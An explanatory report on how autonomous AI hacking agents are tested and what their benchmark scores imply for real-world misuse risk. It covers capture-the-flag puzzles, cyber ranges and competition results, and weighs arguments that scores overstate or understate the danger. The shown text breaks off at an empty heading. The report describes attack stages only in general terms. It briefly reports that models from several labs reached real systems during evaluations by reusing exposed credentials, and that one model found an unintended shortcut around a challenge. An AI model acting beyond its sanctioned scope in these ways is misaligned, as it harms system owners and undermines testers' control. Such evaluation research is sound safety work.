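# Dual-use risks of autonomous offensive AI: benchmark capability and operational reliability

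## How AI agents are used and tested for hacking

An offensive agent is an AI model that is given tools and a goal and takes many steps on its own to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Companies run these agents on their own products and networks to find and fix weaknesses, but criminals and intelligence services can also use them to attack others. AI developers, security firms and government institutes have been testing offensive agents since at least 2024, and scores have risen so fast that some standard tests no longer distinguish between strong models. Even people who accept the scores disagree about how dangerous the agents are.

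A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is a working method for taking advantage of a vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about and so have not fixed.

Hacking skill is *dual use*, meaning that both attackers and defenders can use it. In 2026 Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against real software. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found a zero-day in a widely deployed open-source database and wrote a working exploit for it. Irregular is passing the details to the database's maintainers so they can fix the flaw. If a criminal gang had done the same search first, it could have executed commands and read data on any vulnerable server it could reach.

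### What goes into a score

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a *scaffold*, ordinary software that passes messages between the model and a computer. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple scaffold used at Google DeepMind. A controller program gives the model a goal, a description of the target and instructions for its tools. The model outputs a command. The controller runs it, returns the output to the model with the history so far, and prompts it for the next command. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of turns, which the DeepMind researchers limited to 30.

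Other scaffolds are far more elaborate. According to *ClawSentry* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, Microsoft reported 88.4% on a test of reproducing known flaws for a system that coordinates over a hundred specialised agents, where the best single model reached 83.1%. (The large system also mixes several models, so good organisation may not account for the whole gap.)

Several governments' AI safety institutes also tested whether tools and instructions affect an agent's performance. In the joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), they used two sets of hacking puzzles and took away an agent's ability to run Python code or shell commands, reworded its instructions and changed its limits. They also checked the attempts for causes of failure that have little to do with hacking skill, such as a file missing from the test machine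 or a garbled request to a tool.

The *token budget* is the setting with the clearest measured effect. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a model reads and writes. To keep tests affordable, testers cap how many an agent may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried much higher caps than usual. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the average attempt still cost only around $10. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

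A cap on the tokens an agent can use hides its ability on the longest tasks first, because tasks that take a person longer also take an agent more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a recent model with a cap of 2.5 million tokens had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With a cap of 50 million, the same model had the same chance on tasks of about four hours.

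More spending helps on some security tests but not all. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a widely used set of 40 hacking puzzles, rose with money and tokens. On a test of defensive investigation, though, the best agent used about a tenth as many tokens as some of its rivals.

A percentage score means little without details of how the test was run. *CT0* (2026) notes that a Cybench score reported without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". In the same paper, one open model scored 9 out of 171 when the testers read its answer from the last line of its output, and 4 out of 171 when they took the first text in the same transcripts that matched the pattern of an answer.

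### From a flaw to a finished attack

Much of the testing literature relies on the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares tools, delivers them, uses a vulnerability to get in, installs something that preserves access, sets up a way to send commands from outside, and then carries out the attack's purpose, such as stealing data or encrypting it for ransom. A *foothold* is access to some part of a network from which an attacker can go further. In a large organisation, the foothold is rarely the attacker's goal. The attacker still has to work out what else is on the network, move from machine to machine, and avoid being noticed by any *active defenders*, the people who watch a network and respond to intrusions as they happen.

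Finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and completing an operation are different achievements. An agent can find a flaw that is useless to an attacker. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the flawed code may not run in real deployments, an attacker's input may never reach it, or the flaw may not lead to anything an attacker wants.

A working exploit can also fall short of a full attack. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common web browser and wrote an exploit that ran its own code there, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines such code. Against an ordinary browser, an attacker would need another exploit to get past the sandbox. That would give them access to one person's computer, which is only a first step in an attack on a company.

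### Kinds of test

Tests of offensive agents differ mostly in how much of an intrusion they include. The most common is the *capture-the-flag challenge*, or CTF, a self-contained hacking puzzle that the solver completes by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. CTFs can be graded automatically, and agents' results can be compared with those of human competitors. But the agent knows what it is looking for, which a real attacker often does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says a model's training data may also include solutions to public puzzles. Most CTFs involve only one machine or a few, while a company's network may have thousands.

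An AI agent's results depend heavily on which hacking challenges it is given. In spring 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in several hacking contests. Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in one and, three weeks later, none in another.

*Known-vulnerability benchmarks* use real software instead of puzzles. CyberGym, on which Microsoft's system scored 88.4%, requires agents to reproduce 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. All of these had already been found, so an agent can sometimes succeed partly by recalling a published fix or write-up.

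A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which an agent must link many steps to reach a goal. One of the two ranges in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* imitates a company network and takes 32 steps. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduces an open set of ranges to measure similar abilities. Ranges test planning and recovery from dead ends, which short puzzles barely require. However, they often have no defenders, so an agent can act conspicuously without being stopped.

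Irregular built its FrontierCyber benchmark from real software and devices, including phones, routers, browsers and databases, with most of their defences in place. It doesn't plant flaws or tell the agent where to look, so nobody knows for certain how hard a task is. Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand and revises the estimate after seeing how the models perform. The software also changes over time, so the firm warns against comparing one model's run in June with another's in September.

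Live networks are the most realistic test setting. XBOW, which is developing a hacking agent, reported that its agent had reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where firms invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* cites this as a sign of rising ability, which it is, because the targets were real. But the ranking is a poor measure of ability, since it depends on luck and on which targets the operators pick, and nobody can repeat the test once the owner has fixed the flaw. Invited testers also have less reason to hide than criminal attackers do.

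All of these tests measure what an agent can do alone. Researchers also study *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools already available. They measure it with controlled trials in which one group gets help from the AI and another uses only existing tools, such as a search engine. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish help that lets more people attempt sophisticated attacks from help that lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. A model could greatly speed up professionals but be of little use to beginners.

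### Counting successes

An agent that tries the same task twice may solve it once and fail once. Testers therefore use two different measures, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. *Pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. For a single task on which every fresh attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

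so an agent with a 5% chance per attempt has a 72% chance of at least one success in 25. Across a whole set of tasks, the gap between the measures depends on where the failures fall. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest gets 50% on both, however many attempts it has. An agent that sometimes solves nearly everything looks far better on pass@k. GPT-6 Astra is closer to this case: on ten long attack scenarios its average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of them.

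Which measure matters depends on the consequences of failure. In a test, a failed attempt uses some tokens, and the testers reset the machine. On a real network, it may crash a server or alert a defender, who then shuts the attacker out. The formula no longer applies, because the next attempt does not start afresh. *Operational reliability* is how dependably an agent reaches a real attacker's goal under real conditions, including defenders, incomplete information and mistakes with serious consequences. Pass@1 is closer to it than pass@k, but pass@1 on an undefended puzzle is still a poor measure of it.

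### Two results from 2025

In March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished CTF challenges. It solved 12 of them at least once: both of the trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. (In another version of the paper, the total is 11, including one hard challenge.) Only 16% of its 1,270 attempts succeeded. The model made syntax errors in commands, used options that did not exist, and sometimes kept trying small variations on an idea that had already failed. The researchers judged that the model could neither carry out an attack from end to end nor give significant help with a high-impact one.

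Eight months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Some of the improvement may come from the test setup, since the testers now made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and let the agent search the web. The model also found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, though the company's experts thought it could probably have solved both as intended. But Gemini 2.5 solved only six in the same report's comparison, so better models must account for much of the improvement. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks.

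Also in November 2025, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that their group, Palisade Research, had entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in live hacking competitions. The puzzles were new, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In the strongest of the contests it came 25th of 368 teams, between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. It took 35 minutes to solve a cryptography puzzle that only 8% of the teams solved.

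GPT-5 finished ahead of 93% of the teams that solved at least one challenge, though the paper's headline is that it outperformed 93% of humans. It also had some human help. The researchers pasted puzzles into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and when ChatGPT's solution failed, they showed it the error message. Reworr and colleagues themselves wrote that AI systems still needed human guidance to chain single exploits into a complete campaign.

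Newer models have surpassed both results. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos has completed every task in Cybench and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has solved one of AISI's ranges. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the top human team solved more than the top AI team in at least one large contest in 2026, run by the company Hack The Box.

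*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, holds that the benchmarks give "cyber-capable" a working meaning but do not estimate the real-world risk from autonomous attacks. Irregular concluded from its own tests that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, although it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. People who accept every number in both documents could still disagree about how much a high score implies about harm.

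## The view that test results already show a serious misuse risk

Some government agencies and researchers think agents' scores already give organisations enough reason to prepare for AI-driven attacks, without waiting for such attacks to become common. Their argument has four premises:

1. Agents have solved new and harder tests soon after testers built them.
2. Scores are a lower bound on ability, since more computing, better tools or better instructions would raise them.
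3. Many real targets are weaker than the test networks.
4. Protection has to come before the harm, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

AISI provides most of the test evidence for this view. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the GCHQ spy agency that advises organisations on defending their systems, stresses how weak many real networks are. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, soon after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

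### Hard tests, quickly solved

Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended 32-step cyber range, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that both models solved it in every run they completed.

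AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That surprise is also evidence, because de Zoete's staff test these models professionally and had already seen two of them finish the earlier range, yet they still underestimated the next ones.

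The claim that agents will also solve the next test is an extrapolation from these results. IAPS cites a UK government estimate that hacking capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight. If that pace held, capabilities would grow eightfold in a year instead of a little under threefold. But a growth rate can't be used to predict which tests agents will solve next, and agents have failed some tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also released in the second half of 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges that Irregular rates "Elite", the level above "Hard". Mythos could not finish a range that imitates industrial control systems. Given these failures, the claim that agents solve every test is too strong. The results do support the narrower claim that agents' ability to attack undefended networks has risen faster than well-placed experts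 expected.

### Scores as a floor

AISI describes its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). IAPS had already called the results for Mythos and earlier models a "capability floor".

People who hold this view argue that completing a task shows an agent can do it, while failing may only mean that it lacked the right budget, tools or instructions, all of which an attacker could change. Testers try only a few of the many possible set-ups, so their best result is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

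IAPS gives three reasons to think the gap is large. First, more computing improved performance by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Second, smaller models, some from late 2024, have completed other ranges when given better scaffolds. Third, an attacker could train a model for one kind of operation. IAPS mentions expert warnings that China's practice ranges for attacks on infrastructure could produce suitable training data. The first two reasons rest on experiments, while the third is a conjecture about what a government might do.

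The lower-bound argument is logically sound, but it holds only while the task stays the same. Zero Energy has no security team watching or responding. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Against a network with active defenders, the Zero Energy score is no longer a lower bound, because the task is different and perhaps much harder. AISI acknowledges that the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

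AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally limit what users can get from them. The score may well be higher than anything a user of the public version could achieve. It is a better guide to what an attacker could do with an equally capable model that had no working safeguards.

### Weak targets

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, argued in November 2026 that British organisations had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. As The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports, Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a far larger scale, not because of new kinds of attack. In its annual report, the NCSC said ransomware using AI-powered malware was highly likely to hit the country's critical infrastructure by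 2028.

On this view, an agent can be dangerous without being brilliant, as long as it is competent, cheap and persistent and there are enough neglected systems for it to find. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed security fixes at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about stopping operations to install them.

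IAPS also cites figures in which the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Some of that fall may be an artefact. If the figures group flaws by year of disclosure, the recent averages will look short whatever attackers do, because attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2018 and only weeks to exploit one disclosed in early 2026.

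More direct evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). These few accidents show that some real systems are easier to enter than a carefully built test range, though they do not show how common such systems are.

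According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that today's best models could break into some British company networks. It is most worried about organisations that fall short of two British security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. It does not estimate what share of networks is vulnerable, and the seriousness of the risk depends heavily on that share. Comparing real networks with test ones is also not straightforward. Zero Energy follows many good practices that real companies neglect, but it is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An alert security team might also make a poorly maintained network harder to attack than a well-maintained one that nobody monitors.

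### Preparing before the harm

Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, so its developer cannot monitor its use, ban abusive users or withdraw it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI says that releasing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In mid-2026 it put that lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models to match the new level of ability during 2027.

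That forecast assumes that a recent lag will continue, an assumption AISI treats with caution. AISI estimated the lag from two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and says the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. The lag also varies by task. GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on short tasks and almost seven on ranges, which are closer to a real intrusion, though AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. An error of a few months would change how soon defenders must be ready, but they would still need to prepare.

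In June 2026 the heads of six agencies in the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) made the most urgent official appeal, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They said that AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They cited no test results and did not describe the transformation, so it is hard to judge whether they have been right. Three months later, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

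The agencies' advice is easier to defend than their forecast, because organisations would benefit from following it even if AI changed nothing. The agencies told leaders to expose fewer systems, install fixes faster, replace unsupported equipment, restrict access and rehearse for incidents, and they admitted that none of this was new. Withholding a model's weights, however, has drawbacks. AISI notes that open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and do some kinds of safety research. Irreversibility is a reason for caution in both cases, but a precaution with greater drawbacks needs stronger evidence of danger.

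### Wiblin's reply to the charge of alarmism

Critics accused the press and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, of exaggerating the importance of Mythos. They pointed to benchmarks on which Mythos looked like ordinary progress, and to the absence of visible disasters. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin gave the critics about a 50% chance of being right, then set out the case against them.

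Wiblin mainly argues that people should respond to what AI can do and where it is heading, not to how far one model is ahead of the last. Mythos may only have drawn attention to dangers that had been growing unnoticed. If GPT-5.5 is just as capable, that is worse news, because it means the ability is spreading faster. Wiblin also argues that these benchmarks do not measure the ability that worried people most, which is finding serious zero-days in important software. As a sign of practical impact, he notes that monthly security fixes to Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, an increase he credits to both Mythos and its scaffold.

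Wiblin's case rests on a testable claim, that the absolute level of ability is high, although it can look impossible to disprove because he would find either a big jump or a small one alarming. Anthropic has published cryptographic fingerprints of vulnerabilities it has not yet disclosed. When it releases the details, outsiders can check that it knew of the vulnerabilities when it published the fingerprints, and judge how serious they are.

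Wiblin lists several reasons why no disasters may have been seen yet even if the danger is real. Safeguards may be working, most break-ins may still be undetected, criminals may be slow to change their habits, or Mythos, which few people could use, may be well ahead of other models. Each explanation is plausible, and together they make a few months without a disaster weak evidence against the danger. A longer period would be stronger evidence. If open models matched Mythos for a year and attacks did not increase, restricted access could no longer explain it, and slow habits would be a less plausible explanation too.

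Wiblin retracted his claim that Mythos was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He conceded that iPhones are very hard to break into remotely, and that an AI may find serious flaws in a system without being able to combine enough of them to get in. He stands by his broader message that AI's effect on security demands a major response.

### What the NCSC has changed its mind about

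In its May 2025 report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the British government's probability scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, so the NCSC did not rule such attacks out. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

The title of the NCSC's December 2026 post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), shows how much its tone has changed. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now says that the most capable models can find and carry out a complex attack path, and that any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. That probably applies to the NCSC's own 2025 assessment too, but it had already issued a newer one in November, *Artificial intelligence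 and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028.

This evidence does not refute the 2025 forecast, which concerned real attacks, because Zero Energy is a simulation without defenders. The NCSC itself warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the result does weaken the main reason for believing the forecast, which was that a model could not complete an advanced attack from start to finish without an expert's help.

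In 2025 the NCSC thought only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It now expects that within about a year anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best.

Its view of the attacks themselves has hardly changed. In 2025 it predicted more, faster and better versions of existing attacks, and a widening gap between organisations that keep up and a large number that do not. In the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* of its 2026 annual review, it still expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

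### If defended networks prove much harder

Suppose AISI added a skilled security team to Zero Energy, and the team caught the same models almost every time. The history of quickly solved tests would still be accurate, but it would cover only undefended networks and would not support predictions about defended ones. The lower-bound argument would still be valid but much weaker, because the best recorded score against defenders would be close to zero. Better tools might raise that score, but there would be no evidence yet that they do.

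The premise about weak targets would still hold, because many organisations have nobody watching their networks around the clock, and for them a test range without defenders is fairly realistic. The NCSC thinks that attacks by current models on weaker networks would probably be detectable, but KBY Technologies points out that detection helps only if someone responds in time. The case for preparing early would also still hold for these organisations, including the hospitals and public utilities that IAPS describes as critical but short of resources.

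So the argument would still support a warning to poorly defended organisations, such as a hospital with old equipment and no security staff at night. Well-defended banks and government departments could reasonably wait for better evidence.

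## The view that test results overstate what attackers can do

The case for early preparation depends on inferring what an attacker could do with an agent from what the agent did in a test. Sceptics think this inference is weak. Most accept the scores but argue that a real attack depends on things the tests leave out, and that criminals already have easier ways to break into systems. Some of their arguments concern the chatbots of 2024 and others Mythos in spring 2026, so not all of them apply to the models of December 2026.

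### Capability as one part of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, then at Cisco, made this argument most systematically in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025). They used a standard method from risk analysis, in which an analyst identifies a hazard, here a specific way of misusing a model, then estimates how often it will occur and how much harm it will cause. A benchmark measures how reliably a model performs a chosen task, which is only part of estimating how often the misuse will occur. It doesn't measure whether attackers would choose to use the model or how much harm would result.

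They expect attackers to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them hit many victims at once, needs little expertise, and is no easier for defences to detect than existing methods. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables attacks by people who could not carry them out before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been able to write such messages fluently and almost for free since November 2022. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a free provider of web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never what limited phishers. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that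 scammers write crude messages on purpose, because only the most gullible people reply to them. If Herley is right, testing how convincingly a model writes measures the wrong skill.

The phishing example now seems to support the sceptics less. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary by Jiwon Lim for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had themselves acknowledged that criminals might just be slow to adopt AI.

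### The case study of AI assistants

Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrated the framework with 100 questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during an operation. Each was a request for help with one small technical step and could have come from an ordinary system administrator. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to at least 90% of them. GPT-4 and Claude were right slightly more than half the time, and Gemini a third of the time.

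The two researchers rated the risk as only moderate, even though the models rarely refused and were often useful. The chatbots made people who already had the skills somewhat faster, but did not cut their costs much or let them attack many more victims. A complete beginner still could not have carried out an attack with one.

This is a fair judgement about those models, but the researchers measured only accuracy and estimated everything else, without data on attackers' costs or habits. So the framework identifies the factors a benchmark leaves out but doesn't measure them. The questions also didn't cover breaking into a network and moving through it, the stages where agents have since improved most visibly.

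Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They answer that researchers cannot test everything and need some way to set priorities. That seems right about research budgets, but it leaves most of the objection unanswered, because an early warning is useful even if it doesn't estimate the damage.

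### Clear goals and free mistakes

Unlike an agent solving a puzzle, a real attacker may search for weeks without knowing whether there is anything to find, or which files are worth stealing. This objection applies more to finding flaws than to using them. An attacker can usually tell when an exploit works because it gives them new access, but a model that reports a flaw may be wrong. Cisco warns companies using the spring 2026 models that the models' claims are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless", in guidance quoted in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*.

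Agents can also act conspicuously without penalty in ranges that have no defenders, as AISI acknowledged when it published its Mythos results in April 2026. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) had already listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of CTFs and described plans for ranges with defensive tools.

This objection still applies in December 2026, since Zero Energy has no security team either. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on its short challenges for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on those for evasion, up from 51%. If those challenges are representative, the newer model is better at breaking in but no better at staying hidden. *AgentCyberRange* provides some evidence against the objection, since models in its tests adapted their attacks to defences installed on the target machines.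 However, getting past software on one machine is easier than avoiding detection by a team that watches the whole network.

Unrealistic tests can also make agents look too weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that an agent may fail a test at a point that a person could easily get past, so its score understates the real risk. In December 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) observed that leading models scored around 50% or less on several benchmarks while criminals were already using AI successfully. It attributed this gap to benchmarks missing important complexities of real networks. Sceptics make the same complaint, but here it suggests that the scores were too low. They therefore need to show that a particular omission favours the agent, as the absence of defenders clearly does.

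### How much skilled people still do

Companies that tried Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 found that the models worked best with experienced researchers in charge. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, used them to find 75 flaws in its own products, compared with its usual five to ten a month, but about 30% of the reports were false alarms. According to Axios, XBOW said Mythos was better at auditing code than at confirming exploits, and sometimes overstated how much a finding mattered in practice.

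Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) describes a split between practitioners and policymakers. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but said the response to it "is not substantiated by what we actually know" about its use in the field. An experienced vulnerability researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle for months, if not years, and that the hard part was confirming, ranking and fixing them without breaking anything.

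Much of that work, however, falls only on defenders. A software company has to check every report and fix the real flaws, while an attacker can ignore the false alarms once one exploit works. About seven in ten of Palo Alto's reports were genuine, a rate an attacker would probably find acceptable. Palo Alto's chief product officer, Lee Klarich, told Axios that hackers would not face the same learning curve either, because they already know how to exploit software. The anonymous researcher also conceded that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which lowers the barrier for less skilled people.

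The objection is weaker now than it was in spring. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts without human help, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Attacking an undefended network evidently no longer requires an expert at every step. But AISI gave the model its target and objective, and the model did not have to judge what a victim would pay or to recover after being caught.

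CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to gain most from AI. They can check a model's output, and they previously lacked the staff to work at the speed AI allows. Elite state hackers already had most of what AI offers, while beginners often cannot recognise a model's mistakes. This is a narrower claim than saying AI turns anyone into a hacker, but it isn't very reassuring, because the moderately skilled groups include ransomware gangs with hundreds of victims.

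### Stolen passwords and old flaws

Criminals may also have little use for advanced skills, since an intruder with a valid password does not need a zero-day. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software, and that weaknesses in identity, such as stolen or leaked passwords, played a material role in almost 90% of Palo Alto's investigations. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, told Insurance Journal that most threats still did not rely on AI and that some ransomware attacks already took under an hour.

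On this view, AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The security firm CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but CSIS notes that most relied on existing tactics. CSIS treats Anthropic's 2025 report of a largely AI-run espionage campaign as significant but unusual. It worries that organisations preparing for AI-written zero-day exploits will neglect passwords and monitoring.

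Using these figures against the test results has two problems. First, they describe what attackers chose to do when new exploits were scarce and expensive, and attackers may choose differently if AI makes exploits cheap. Second, agents can also use old flaws and stolen passwords. In November 2026 the NCSC said that AI can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The figures are therefore a good reason not to concentrate on zero-days, but they are weak evidence that agents add little.

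CSIS is closer to the NCSC than its tone suggests, since both expect AI mainly to speed up familiar attacks.

### Test conditions and commercial motives

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders could not tell under what conditions Mythos had found vulnerabilities or how much people had helped. In a second post, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He argued that a prominent test had run with the sandbox off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

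Anthropic had disclosed the missing sandbox. Its documentation, quoted in *The Boy That Cried Mythos* on the hostile security blog flyingpenguin, describes a test version of Firefox "without the browser’s process sandbox and other defense-in-depth mitigations". But the headline figure from that test deserves suspicion. According to *Against credulous AI hype*, Mythos fully succeeded 72% of the time, nearly always using the same two bugs, which had since been fixed. When Anthropic removed them, the rate fell to 4.4%. Even CSIS, which thinks the fears are misplaced, repeats a 72.4% success rate without this caveat.

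Marcus's point about open models relies on work by AISLE, a security start-up with its own commercial stake. The small models it used recognised the same flaws, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* explains that AISLE had told them which code to examine and what sort of flaw to look for. Recognising a flaw with this help is far easier than finding it in a large program.

Other critics pointed to missing information. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated tools and no false alarm rate. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf also argues that withholding the model served the company's "safety first" image while preventing experts from checking its claims. Schneier argues in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody can tell whether the published successes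 are typical without knowing the false alarm rate in the unfiltered output.

Anthropic has a commercial motive to exaggerate, because an alarming announcement also advertises a powerful product. Insurance Journal notes that the reaction to Mythos raised Anthropic's stature as well as the perceived threat. This motive is a good reason to check the company's claims, but it doesn't show that they are false, and outsiders have now done a good deal of checking. AISI, which has no product to sell, ran Mythos on The Last Ones, a cyber range that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

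Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks test exploit writing. On finding vulnerabilities, Epoch could not separate the model's ability from the accompanying surge in spending. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program, saw no improvement over earlier tools. Epoch's analysis is only partly independent because many of the scores came from the developers. Marcus's phrase "incrementally better" still looks wrong for exploit writing, though it may be right for finding vulnerabilities.

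Neither Marcus nor Khlaaf was writing about GPT-6.2 Astra. Its results on Zero Energy come from AISI, so a developer's marketing cannot explain them. Marcus wants governments to oversee what companies release because the public cannot easily tell real danger from advertising, and that conclusion has held up better than the doubts about Mythos.

### The 2025 framework in late 2026

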